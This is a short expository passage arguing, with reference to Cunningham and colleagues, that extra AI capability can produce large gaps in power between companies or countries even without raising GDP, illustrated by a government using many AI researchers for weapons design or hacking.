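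Extra AI ability can still matter when it adds nothing to GDP. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small lead in technical skill could turn into a large gap in power between companies or countries. A government with a thousand times as many AI researchers as its rival could use them to design weapons or break into computer systems, even if its GDP had not grown.
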